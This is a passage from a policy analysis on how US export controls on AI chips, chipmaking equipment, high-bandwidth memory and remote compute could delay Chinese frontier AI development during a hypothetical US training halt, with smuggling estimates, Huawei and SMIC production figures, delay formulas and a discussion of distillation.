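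The Act may not require signals. Rehman (2026), who is not a lawyer, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March lets Commerce choose among several methods, including "periodic" site audits, and gives it up to a year to impose one. She is right that an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them. Foster's version of the options also includes statements by the companies, which would not catch smugglers who lie.

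The Act is close to becoming law. Congressional leaders had agreed by 3 December to put it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, but the final vote had not yet taken place (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying a chip's identity and location. The software covers just over 100,000 chips so far, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. The requirement does not apply to other kinds of buyers, and the software cannot locate chips that smugglers have already moved and disconnected. Huang (2026) conceded in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that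 "no company alone can stop smuggling".

### The smuggling trade under a halt

Smuggling grows when the legal supply shrinks. After the US restricted the H20 in April 2025, smugglers sold more than $1 billion of AI chips in China in about three months, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch cites. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Selling them is legal inside China, so US investigators can expect little help there.

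A halt would make chip smuggling more profitable. American developers with idle training chips might sell some of them, which would lower the price in the United States, while the loss of legal sales and rentals would raise it abroad. More smuggling would then start inside the United States, where a broker can buy used chips without creating an export record. A halt law should therefore require anyone who resells a large number of chips to report the sale, even when the buyer and seller are both American.

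If the halt also covered France and the United Arab Emirates, which now buy chips legally, smugglers would gain customers there. Unless those governments joined the halt, their customs officers would have no reason to stop a shipment.

How much leakage a halt could tolerate depends on its threshold. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations needs about 40,000 H100s for a year. Suppose a developer starts with no chips, receives smuggled ones at a steady rate and puts each to work on the same run as it arrives. On average each chip will have worked for half the time since the halt began, so the run takes:

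years = √(80,000 ÷ H100-equivalents smuggled per year)

| Smuggled per year, in H100-equivalents | Years to 5 × 10²⁶ | Years to 5 × 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 480,000 (Epoch's median for 2025) | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 89,000 | 0.9 | 3 |
| 48,000 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| 8,900 | 3 | 9.5 |

Enforcement would have to cut smuggling by about 98% from its 2025 level to keep such a developer below the lower threshold for three years. The remaining 2% is about 3,900 B200s a year, or fewer than 500 servers. For a threshold ten times higher, a cut of about 80% would be enough.

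These limits are strict because the calculation assumes that one developer gets every smuggled chip. Smugglers sell to many buyers, so the real limits are higher unless a government gathers the chips in one place. But China's developers already own enough compute to cross both thresholds.

Enforcement would also have to be faster. At the 2025 rate in the table, a developer could cross the lower threshold in about five months, while Commerce took about two years to list Megaspeed. BIS would need to stop all shipments to a buyer as soon as the buyer refused an inspection or could not account for its chips, and resume them only after the buyer proved where the chips were.

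## Limiting chip production outside US control

Chinese developers can buy chips from Huawei without an export licence, because the sale takes place within China. Unlike smugglers and cloud tenants, developers who do this don't depend on chips that American companies design. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make chips equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s in 2026. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, but at 40% utilisation those chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 17 days.

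BIS can use the foreign direct product rule to control AI chips made almost anywhere outside the United States. Only China has a large industry that could keep making AI chips against the US government's wishes. That industry still buys many of its chipmaking machines abroad, and withholding them is the main way to limit its output.

### What it takes to make an AI chip

A chip designer sends its plans to a factory called a foundry, which prints circuits on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into dies. A packaging plant then mounts the dies beside stacks of fast memory. Chinese companies can do all of this, but they do some steps better than others.

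| Part | Main Chinese companies | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Huawei, Alibaba, Cambricon | Huawei's newest chip has about half an H100's speed |
| Processor dies | SMIC | About half the transistor density of TSMC's best |
| High-bandwidth memory | CXMT, XMC | Production only beginning |
| Packaging | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | Strong, with many tools still free of US controls |

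Huawei makes up for its weak chips by connecting many of them. Its next system links 8,192 Ascend 950s, and ten such systems would match the rated speed of about 41,000 H100s, enough for a training run on the scale of Grok 4 in a year. Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute China produces. CNA reports that Alibaba's chief executive called its new Zhenwu V900 the "most powerful" AI chip in China. But Alibaba had sold 470,000 chips by ChinaTalk's April count, equivalent to only 70,500 H100s. Cambricon planned to make half a million chips in 2026, more than triple the 142,000 expected for 2025 (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void* (2025)).

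Chinese AI chips perform worse in practice than their rated speeds suggest. DeepSeek's researchers found that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, performs 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Its rated speed would suggest nearly 80%. DeepSeek also failed to complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascends, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. Developers may have made progress since. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, one of several claims that Cunningham examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

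SMIC's difficulty is lithography, the printing of circuits with light. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes and SMIC cannot buy. SMIC instead uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes each wafer several times to print finer lines than one exposure could. This is slow, and about 40% of the resulting chips work, compared with the usual 80% (Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*).

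A poor yield makes each chip more expensive, but it does not seem to be what limits Huawei's output. A standard wafer has room for about 140 of the Ascend 950's dies. At a 40% yield, 56 of them work, and each chip needs two:

56 ÷ 2 = 28 chips per wafer

Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. That would take about 38,000 wafers, or 3,200 a month, plus a few more for chips that fail in packaging. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in September 2025 that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. The 950 would use only about 5% of that capacity, though smartphone chips and other companies' AI chips also need some of it.

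### Memory is the bottleneck

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies wired very densely to the processor. Without it, a fast processor sits idle waiting for data. The three large producers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Huawei's output in 2026 therefore depends on the memory it can obtain. Epoch's estimates of Huawei's chip production are below, with H100-equivalents calculated from rated speeds.

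| Chip | Number | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

More than 40% of this compute uses foreign memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Even the figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source.

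Huawei's 950PR chip shows how the company can get around the shortage. Epoch thinks Huawei designed it to read users' prompts, which needs less memory speed than writing answers. The chip has about half the H100's memory speed and half its arithmetic speed, so the ratio between the two is about the same. Training, like reading prompts, processes text in large batches, so someone planning a halt should not assume that the 950PR is useless for training.

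The Institute for Progress has a lower estimate of Huawei's output than Epoch does. According to Feith, it expects 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. At 2.5 H100s to a B300, Huawei's output would be 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch's figure. Both estimates put Huawei far behind, but the difference matters because a halt depends on how much compute China can add.

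### Controls on equipment and memory

The Netherlands has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 it extended its controls to the best DUV machines. The United States began broad controls on chipmaking equipment in October 2022, and Japan has also tightened its rules (BOFIT, 2026).

Chinese companies bought as much of the remaining equipment as they could. Their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. They spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). By one estimate that Hindustan Times quotes, China now has at least 340 of these machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023.

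In December 2024, BIS added two foreign direct product rules aimed at China's advanced chipmaking (Faegre Drinker (2024)) and brought high-bandwidth memory (HBM) under control (Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). Chinese companies had already stockpiled over 10 million HBM stacks. The Council on Foreign Relations points out a gap in the control, which bans separate sales to China of the HBM used in an H200 but allows the same memory through inside a licensed H200.

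US and allied export controls still do not match. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that US rules bar American toolmakers from servicing machines in China's advanced chip factories, but the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may still do so. Epoch lists an etching tool for stacked chips as controlled when the American company Lam Research makes it, but not when Tokyo Electron does. A Chinese factory can often replace a banned American machine with a Japanese one.

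The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would press allies to adopt US rules. It would ban sales of immersion DUV machines, the most capable kind of DUV, to any buyer in China. It would also have BIS refuse licenses by default for equipment, spare parts and servicing at all sites of five named Chinese companies, SMIC, Huawei, CXMT, Hua Hong and the memory maker YMTC (Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*). Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, which the US government could extend by up to 90 days. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain US technology.

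Congressional leaders have agreed to include the MATCH Act, with few changes, in the same defence bill as the Chip Security Act (Eastland). The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in late November that his government was focused on "making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed" (Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The act would also expose ASML to the heavy penalties that Beijing adopted this year for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions.

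The bill's biggest weakness for a halt is its timetable, which allows up to eight months for diplomacy. That is reasonable for keeping an alliance together, but it also gives Chinese factories time to buy machines and spare parts. Negotiations for a halt would have to be finished, or at least well advanced, before the halt became public. The Netherlands and Japan could also hold back deliveries while they negotiated.

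### How TSMC made chips for Huawei

Huawei got some of its chips from outside China despite US controls. In 2024 it obtained about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, which Epoch describes as a shell company. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC-made dies (The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*). If all of them had gone into 910Cs, which use two dies each, they would have supplied about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, almost as much compute as China now rents abroad.

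TSMC's problem was that a foundry knows who placed an order but may not know who is behind that customer. In January 2025 BIS responded with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Foundries and packaging companies now had to presume that any processor made with 16-nanometre technology or better was a controlled AI chip. (The nanometre figures are names for generations of technology, and smaller means newer.)

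A company could overcome the presumption in three ways:

1. A designer that BIS had approved or authorised could certify that the chip was below the control thresholds.
2. A foundry that packaged the chip outside China and the other embargoed countries could certify that it had fewer than a set number of transistors.
3. An approved packaging company could give similar assurances about the finished chip.

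Chinese designers could still use the last two routes. Some had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre technology until November 2026, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. TSMC could check a design's computing power and decide for itself that the chip needed no licence.

The November rule closed both routes to designers from China, several other groups of countries and the five countries with a high diversion risk. According to National Law Review, BIS considers both where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered. Unless a designer from these countries is approved or authorised, the chip will now normally need a licence. No company from mainland China is on the approved list.

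According to two people who spoke to Reuters, TSMC then told staff to halt affected customers' orders for chips at 16 nanometres and below unless they had a US licence. It will generally offer those customers only 28- and 40-nanometre technology, without HBM or advanced packaging. Samsung, whose customers include Baidu's chip unit and ByteDance, also suspended some deliveries (Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*). Neither company has confirmed the details, and TSMC has said only that it will comply with the rule.

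The rule also affects many chips unrelated to AI training. TSMC makes processors for the phone companies Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, and it has reportedly put some non-Chinese designers' orders on hold too (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). An industry source told the Financial Times that BIS would probably license phone chips, though applying could delay production. Despite these delays, a halt would need the control this rule provides. Two foundries in allied territory can stop an order before they make the chip, which is much easier than finding a smuggled one in Shenzhen.

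A halt would need the same control over designers in other countries. If Mistral could no longer buy from Nvidia, it might have a European company design a training chip and have TSMC make it. BIS could prevent that by requiring a licence for the chip, whatever the designer's nationality.

### Replacing the chips China rents

China rents about 1.2 million H100-equivalents abroad. If it lost them all at the start of 2027, the time to replace them would depend on how fast Huawei's output grew and which memory it could use. Take the chips that use Chinese-made memory of any kind, about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, and suppose that output grows by 50% a year:

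2027: 500,000 × 1.5 = 750,000

2028: 750,000 × 1.5 = 1,125,000

Huawei would need 450,000 more chips after the end of 2027, or 40% of its 2028 output, so it would have replaced the rented chips by about May 2028. The table shows the same calculation for two other starting points. It also shows the case in which Chinese chips deliver only half their rated speed in training, so Huawei would need twice as many to replace the rented compute.

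| Output counted | 2026, in H100-equivalents | Growth a year | Replaced by | If worth half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Huawei's chips | 880,000 | 50% | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| Chips with any Chinese-made memory | 500,000 | 50% | Mid-2028 | Spring 2029 |
| Chips with Chinese HBM only | 120,000 | 190% | Late 2028 | Spring 2029 |

The first row is optimistic because smugglers would have to replace the stockpiled memory and then keep increasing the supply. The growth rate in the last row is roughly what Huawei would need to reach Epoch's 2028 estimate of just under a million H100-equivalents. It depends on CXMT increasing its HBM wafer use from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 a month two years later. Other Chinese chipmakers would bring all these dates forward a little if they could get memory without taking it from Huawei.

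### Self-sufficiency by 2028

Whether China can supply its own AI chips by 2028 depends on what counts as self-sufficient. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic chips will take almost 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, which would make China nearly self-sufficient by market share. But a country that imports very few chips will have a high domestic share even if it makes few itself.

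The quantity of chips China could make would still fall well short of what it could import and rent. The Institute for Progress projects that China's compute will grow by 4.2 million H100-equivalents in 2027 if it can keep importing and renting chips. Huawei is expected to produce less than a quarter of that in 2028 using Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chips with slower memory could add substantially to this, but Huawei's published plans do not include more of them.

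SMIC aims to produce 100,000 wafers a month at 7 and 5 nanometres, five times as many as when it began the expansion, and half a million by 2030 (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, 2026). But those wafers can't become AI chips without memory. The chips will also lag behind American ones. Epoch expects the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be Huawei's first to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024.

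China is even further behind in chipmaking equipment. The broker Bernstein, quoted in Hindustan Times, estimates that local companies now supply more than 25% of the chipmaking tools sold in China, up from less than 10% five years ago. Nobody has confirmed that the main Chinese DUV machine is being used in production, and Epoch doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. So China will probably be able to equip its data centres mostly with domestic chips by 2028, if it accepts fewer and slower ones, but it will not be able to build the chip factories alone.

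Output could grow much faster after that. In a scenario that Epoch calls optimistic, China's memory makers expand about eighteenfold by the end of 2030, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, at least twice as much compute as China has today.

Huawei also hopes to get around its lithography limit by stacking processor dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It has started with phone chips and plans the first stacked Ascend AI chip for 2030. Small dies are much easier to stack because each is less likely to contain a defect. Epoch calculates that if 70% of phone dies work, the same defect rate would leave 12% of the largest AI dies working. A stack of two untested dies would then work about half the time for phone chips and about 1% of the time for the largest AI chips. Still, the United States and its allies do not yet restrict exports of most of the tools that bond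 the dies together. A government preparing for a long halt would want to restrict them before Chinese factories have bought what they need.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese production

Opponents of tighter controls argue that these controls force China to build what it would otherwise buy. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the MATCH Act would accelerate Chinese development of rival technology. He has an interest in protecting ASML's sales, but he also knows the business well. Chinese customers help pay for the research that keeps ASML ahead, and when they cannot buy from ASML, they have to support a local supplier, even if its first machines are bad.

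DeepSeek adapted its V4 model for Huawei's chips before releasing it in April, and Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. Huawei's software may also improve as more developers use it and find its faults, as Nvidia's did.

But much of this demand comes from Beijing. Chinese authorities have told companies to switch to domestic chips (Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году*), and they held back most of the H200s that Washington had approved. China was also pursuing self-sufficiency for its own reasons. Bajarin (2026), in *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*, thinks it aims to keep its AI industry running even if foreign supplies stop, and will accept slower chips to do so. Moolenaar similarly argues that Beijing will use ASML's equipment to build an industry that eventually pushes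 ASML out. If he is right, continued sales would delay China's independence very little.

Controls on chips and controls on equipment affect Huawei differently. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more customers, but it currently cannot supply the ones it has, and the price of its 950PR has reportedly risen by about 20%. More orders therefore bring Huawei more money but few extra chips until the factories expand. Equipment and memory controls slow that expansion and, unlike H200 sales, do not give Chinese developers more chips.

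In a halt of two or three years, the controls would probably reduce Chinese production far more than they encouraged it, because new memory lines and lithography machines take years to develop. Over ten years, the net effect is much less certain, because China would have had time to replace the foreign machines and Washington would have used up its leverage.

A ban on DUV machines would also affect products unrelated to a halt. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it could not expand that production without the machines. Allied governments might accept these effects for a halt they had helped to design, but they would be harder to persuade otherwise.

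### Machines already in Chinese factories

The Chinese chipmaker SMIC can make chips in its Shanghai factories without US permission. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot inspect SMIC's production lines, and once a chip is in a data centre, it is too late to stop its use by refusing a licence. The United States and its allies can still withhold spare parts, software updates and repairs, which the factories need because their lithography machines require constant maintenance.

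Withdrawing maintenance would reduce SMIC's output, but AI chip production would probably be the last to fall. If SMIC lost four-fifths of its advanced capacity, it could still make 12,000 wafers a month, nearly four times what Huawei's Ascend 950s needed in 2026. Beijing could order SMIC to make AI chips before phone chips.

Machines that break down without ASML's maintenance might not stay broken. A lithography specialist who writes as Lithos Graphein told Hindustan Times that they would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to make its own. It could hire ASML's local engineers, take some of the machines apart and learn from their data. Threatening to withdraw maintenance may therefore be more useful than withdrawing it, at least while China has no replacement.

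Memory production is the best remaining target for a halt, because CXMT has yet to build most of its planned HBM capacity. If it could get no more equipment, it might stay near 30,000 wafers a month instead of reaching 100,000. Epoch's figures imply that even 30,000 would supply several hundred thousand Ascends a year, enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's within months. At a threshold ten times higher, a developer would need 400,000 H100-equivalents for a full year. Holding CXMT at its present capacity could then meaningfully reduce the number of such runs that China's new chips could support, but it would not limit what Chinese developers could do with the chips they already own.

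## Estimating how much time the controls buy

Chip controls can only delay foreign developers from crossing a halt's threshold, because those developers already own chips and China's factories are making more. To judge whether the delay would outlast the halt, the halt's designers have to estimate how many months of delay result from the computing power the controls deny.

### From lost chips to months

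Suppose that a country's compute grows by a factor g each year, and that a control removes a share s of it without changing how fast the rest grows. The country gets back to its old level after d years, where

(1 − s) × g^d = 1

Solving for d gives

d = ln(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. From then on, the country reaches every level of compute d years later than it otherwise would have. Rented chips make up about a third of the compute that China can use to train frontier models. If China lost all of them and the rest grew 2.5-fold a year, the delay would be

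ln(1.5) ÷ ln(2.5) = 0.405 ÷ 0.916 ≈ 0.44 years, or about five months

A growth factor of 2.5 is a mid-range assumption. The Institute for Progress (IFP) expects China's compute to grow about 1.9-fold from 2026 to 2027, while the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, a Croatian news report from Bug. The table gives the delay in months for several growth rates.

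| Share of compute lost | g = 1.9 | g = 2.5 | g = 3.3 | g = 2.5, and methods triple yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| A third | 7.6 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Half | 13.0 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| Nine-tenths | 43.0 | 30.2 | 23.1 | 13.7 |

The last column allows for algorithmic progress, as researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. If better methods triple what each chip can achieve every year, China's effective compute (its chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods) grows 7.5-fold a year, and losing a third of its chips sets it back only about two and a half months.

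The length of the delay depends on how the halt defines its threshold. If the threshold is a number of operations, the delay is five months, because better methods don't help a developer reach it. If the threshold is a level of capability, better methods help a developer reach it sooner, and the delay is closer to two and a half months.

The shorter figure is probably a little too short, because finding better methods also takes chips. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), so a developer that loses a third of its chips will improve its methods more slowly. Some innovations save more compute in larger training runs, which favours whoever has the most chips.

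We can use IFP's figures to check the assumption that methods improve threefold each year. IFP estimates that the top US developers have 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, and that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. That implies 16-fold growth in 13 months, or about 13-fold a year. If chips account for a factor of 3.3, methods must account for the remaining factor of about four. The leading companies' compute has probably grown faster than the world's total, which would make the factor from methods smaller, so threefold is reasonable.

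Progress in methods is also uneven. Epoch notes that reasoning models brought a much larger gain than most innovations. A shortage of chips may encourage such gains. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Z.ai (Zhipu) released GLM-5.4 in late November and claims that a new design lets this 750-billion-parameter model match models three or four times its size.

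### Controls that slow growth

Cutting off rented chips removes a share of China's compute at once. Refusing new chips, or the machines to make them, slows its growth instead. If yearly growth falls from g to h, then after t years the country has grown by a factor of h^t, a level it would otherwise have reached in t × ln(h) ÷ ln(g) years. The delay is the difference:

d = t × (1 − ln(h) ÷ ln(g))

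This delay grows as long as the control lasts. If annual growth falls from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold, China loses almost seven months a year, putting it about 13 months behind schedule after two years and 20 after three. If the efficiency of methods still triples every year, it loses about three months a year.

In a halt of six months, losing rented chips would delay China more than losing new ones. In a halt of several years, the limits on new chips and factories would matter much more.

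Moonshot may soon face the second kind of delay. It released major versions of its Kimi model in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that Moonshot expects the interval to grow from six months to 12 or longer if it loses all its overseas compute. The person also said the next version, K4, could slip to around the middle of 2027. That would make K4 about six months late, and if the interval stayed at a year, the version after it would be a year late. Moonshot is trying to avoid this by renting more compute in Europe, but the remote access rule covers that too.

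Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is also late. The company had planned to release it in November, and one of Reuters' sources said the new rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the source blamed part of the existing delay on American efforts to stop distillation, so the chip controls didn't cause all of it. All these dates come from anonymous insiders, and Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately comment.

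The formulas treat a country as one developer. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that export controls are less able to affect a single training run than a whole industry. The industry can suffer badly while its strongest company carries on. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* expects the controls to hurt DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai most, because they are unprofitable and have to keep releasing models to raise money. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have other income and large stockpiles. A halt fails when the first foreign developer passes the halt's threshold, so its designers should plan around the company that the controls slow least.

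### ChinaTalk's estimate for the remote access rule

ChinaTalk's headline estimate is that the remote access rule will set China back by about six "months of compute delay". A three-month delay means that China reaches in June the compute it would otherwise have reached in March. The model counts installed chips, including rented ones, in clusters of more than 2,000.

The biggest unknown in the model is the share of rented compute that the rule stops, which accounts for about half the spread in the results. That share depends on which rentals the rule covers, how many licences BIS grants and how much compute leaks through intermediaries. Stopping another 10 percentage points of rented compute delays China by a little more than a month by the end of 2028, according to ChinaTalk.

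If that relationship holds all the way from zero, a six-month delay means the rule stops a little over half of the rented compute. A weakly enforced rule that stopped a fifth would cause a delay of a little over two months, and one that stopped nine-tenths would cause a delay of about ten months.

These delays are longer than the simple formula gives. With rented chips at a third of the total and compute growing 2.5-fold a year, each 10 points adds only about half a month. The delays are probably longer because Chinese companies expected to rent much more by 2028, so the rule removes future compute as well as present compute. If China's compute grew 1.9-fold a year, stopping nine-tenths of the rented chips would cause a ten-month delay only if rented chips would otherwise have made up about 46% of its frontier compute by 2028. That share is plausible, since analysts expected it to keep rising.

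ChinaTalk's figure is for compute, not capability. ChinaTalk expects the capability gap to be narrower, because Chinese developers can learn from American ones and might steal their model weights.

### How Chinese developers follow American ones

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14, according to Epoch AI. That is less than the 13 months IFP would expect from the difference in compute. In a December analysis of what would happen if the United States slowed down, ChinaTalk concluded that China is about six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work.

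Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers and on its reasoning if the model displays it, probably accounts for most of the difference. It saves a great deal of compute because American companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American firms use more than half their computing resources for such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can skip much of the trial and error and train on the successful answers.

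Training a small model on examples from a stronger one can improve it a lot. DeepSeek did this with 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. But smaller copies lose more of the original's ability. In Epoch's comparison, DeepSeek's R1 model scored 79.8% on AIME, a hard mathematics test, while a 32-billion-parameter model trained on its outputs scored 72.6% and a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 28.9%.

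IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months, which 80,000 Hours compares to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The two figures are consistent, since a fourfold increase takes about 6.5 months if effective compute at the frontier grows 13-fold a year.

Some people who train models think distillation matters less than this. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the American company Zyphra, argues that distilled answers mostly give a model a starting point, and that the big improvements come from the developer's later reinforcement learning. It adds that China has plenty of experts who could write training data themselves, at greater cost. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* likewise judges that the campaigns Anthropic described had very mixed effects. If these essays are right, a US halt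 would slow China by less than IFP's figures imply. Epoch takes a middle view, guessing that distillation cuts the compute a developer needs several-fold, but not enough to make up for a tenfold gap.

Chinese developers can also follow American companies in other ways. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting" for this, after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. Developers can copy methods already shown to work, and buy the same datasets and practice tasks months later, when suppliers sell them for far less. They can also pick up ideas from published research, gossip and new employees, or steal a model's weights. Even knowing that something is possible helps. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less compute.

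| Source | China's gap now | Gap without following |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | 6–7 months | 13–14 months |
| Saif Khan, in Hindustan Times | 3–6 months | Almost double |
| Astral Codex Ten | 1–2 years | 4–5 years |

The last row is an outlier. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives an interpretation of Beijing's own strategy, and its longer gap also depends on the assumption that China gets no smuggled chips.

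American companies began cutting off distillation this autumn. Anthropic says early evidence suggests it has reduced the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says testers who tried to recover its models' hidden reasoning succeeded less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. These defences and the chip controls could together widen the gap to about nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

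Technical measures against distillation may not hold. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them, and resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. Users of a coding model also need to see the code it writes and many of the actions it takes, so a Chinese developer can learn from those without seeing its reasoning. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil.

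### Less to copy during a halt

If Chinese developers owe half their position to following US developers, they should slow down when US developers do. ChinaTalk considers a mild case in which US companies hold each new model back for an extra six months. Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk also concludes that limiting the compute US companies use for research would eliminate a good part of the US lead, but probably not all of it.

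A halt is much stricter than either policy because the leader stops completely. This helps the follower at first, since the best American model stops improving while a Chinese developer learns from it. Copying can bring that developer close to the halted level, but not much further. ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming reportedly gave this as a reason for banning the distillation of outside models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese news report that paraphrases him as saying distillation would at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to surpass Claude. Epoch agrees that only a developer's own innovations give it a chance to overtake.

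Chinese developers do innovate. DeepSeek invented a widely admired way to reduce the memory a model needs, and more than half the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin. But AI Under Heaven argues that most of this innovation has gone into building products that the Americans had already shown were worth building. DeepSeek was considering nuclear fusion and air taxis, among other things, before its founder saw ChatGPT and decided to bet on language models.

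Chinese companies might not stay dependent on US research during a long halt. Once they had no new US work left to follow, they would have to spend more on original research, and some would become good at it. A six-month halt would probably end before this made much difference, but a five-year halt would last long enough for it to matter.

### Would China overtake a halted United States?

The argument that the United States can slow down without losing its lead rests mainly on compute. Parrack estimates that a leading US developer's 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes its research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese rival's at equal capability. On these figures, research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute. A US company could therefore use twice its rival's research compute, still extend its lead, and use the rest for safety and security. Slowing down might be less of a setback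 than it seems, since OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. It would also give companies time to protect their models from theft, and no lead is secure without that protection.

But Parrack is defending a slower pace, with companies still improving their models. In a full halt, the United States would do no frontier training, so its faster research wouldn't help until the halt ended. One of his arguments still applies in a halt. With nine times China's compute, the United States could keep running far more AI workers than China, although China's might eventually be better.

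Lifland and colleagues, who expect slower US development to slow China too, include a pause among their options, but only as a stopgap until companies can resume under tighter rules. One such rule would bar companies from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finished training. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, expects the decisive period for AI to fall in 2027 and 2028, when China's main chip foundry will still be catching up (*Why America Wins*). That makes it a good time for chip controls to work, but if progress would otherwise be fastest in those years, a halt would also give up more progress then than at other times.

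President Trump holds the opposing view, that a slowdown could let China pull ahead. In June, his former AI adviser David Sacks put the American lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Stanford's AI Index suggests that Chinese models have largely erased the lead, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), but others say that test scores overstate what China can do with so few chips.

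Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* objects that nobody could check whether China was slowing down, so an international agreement would in practice restrain only the United States. A purely domestic halt doesn't depend on Chinese promises, but it would restrain only the United States by design, leaving chip controls as the only means of slowing AI development abroad.

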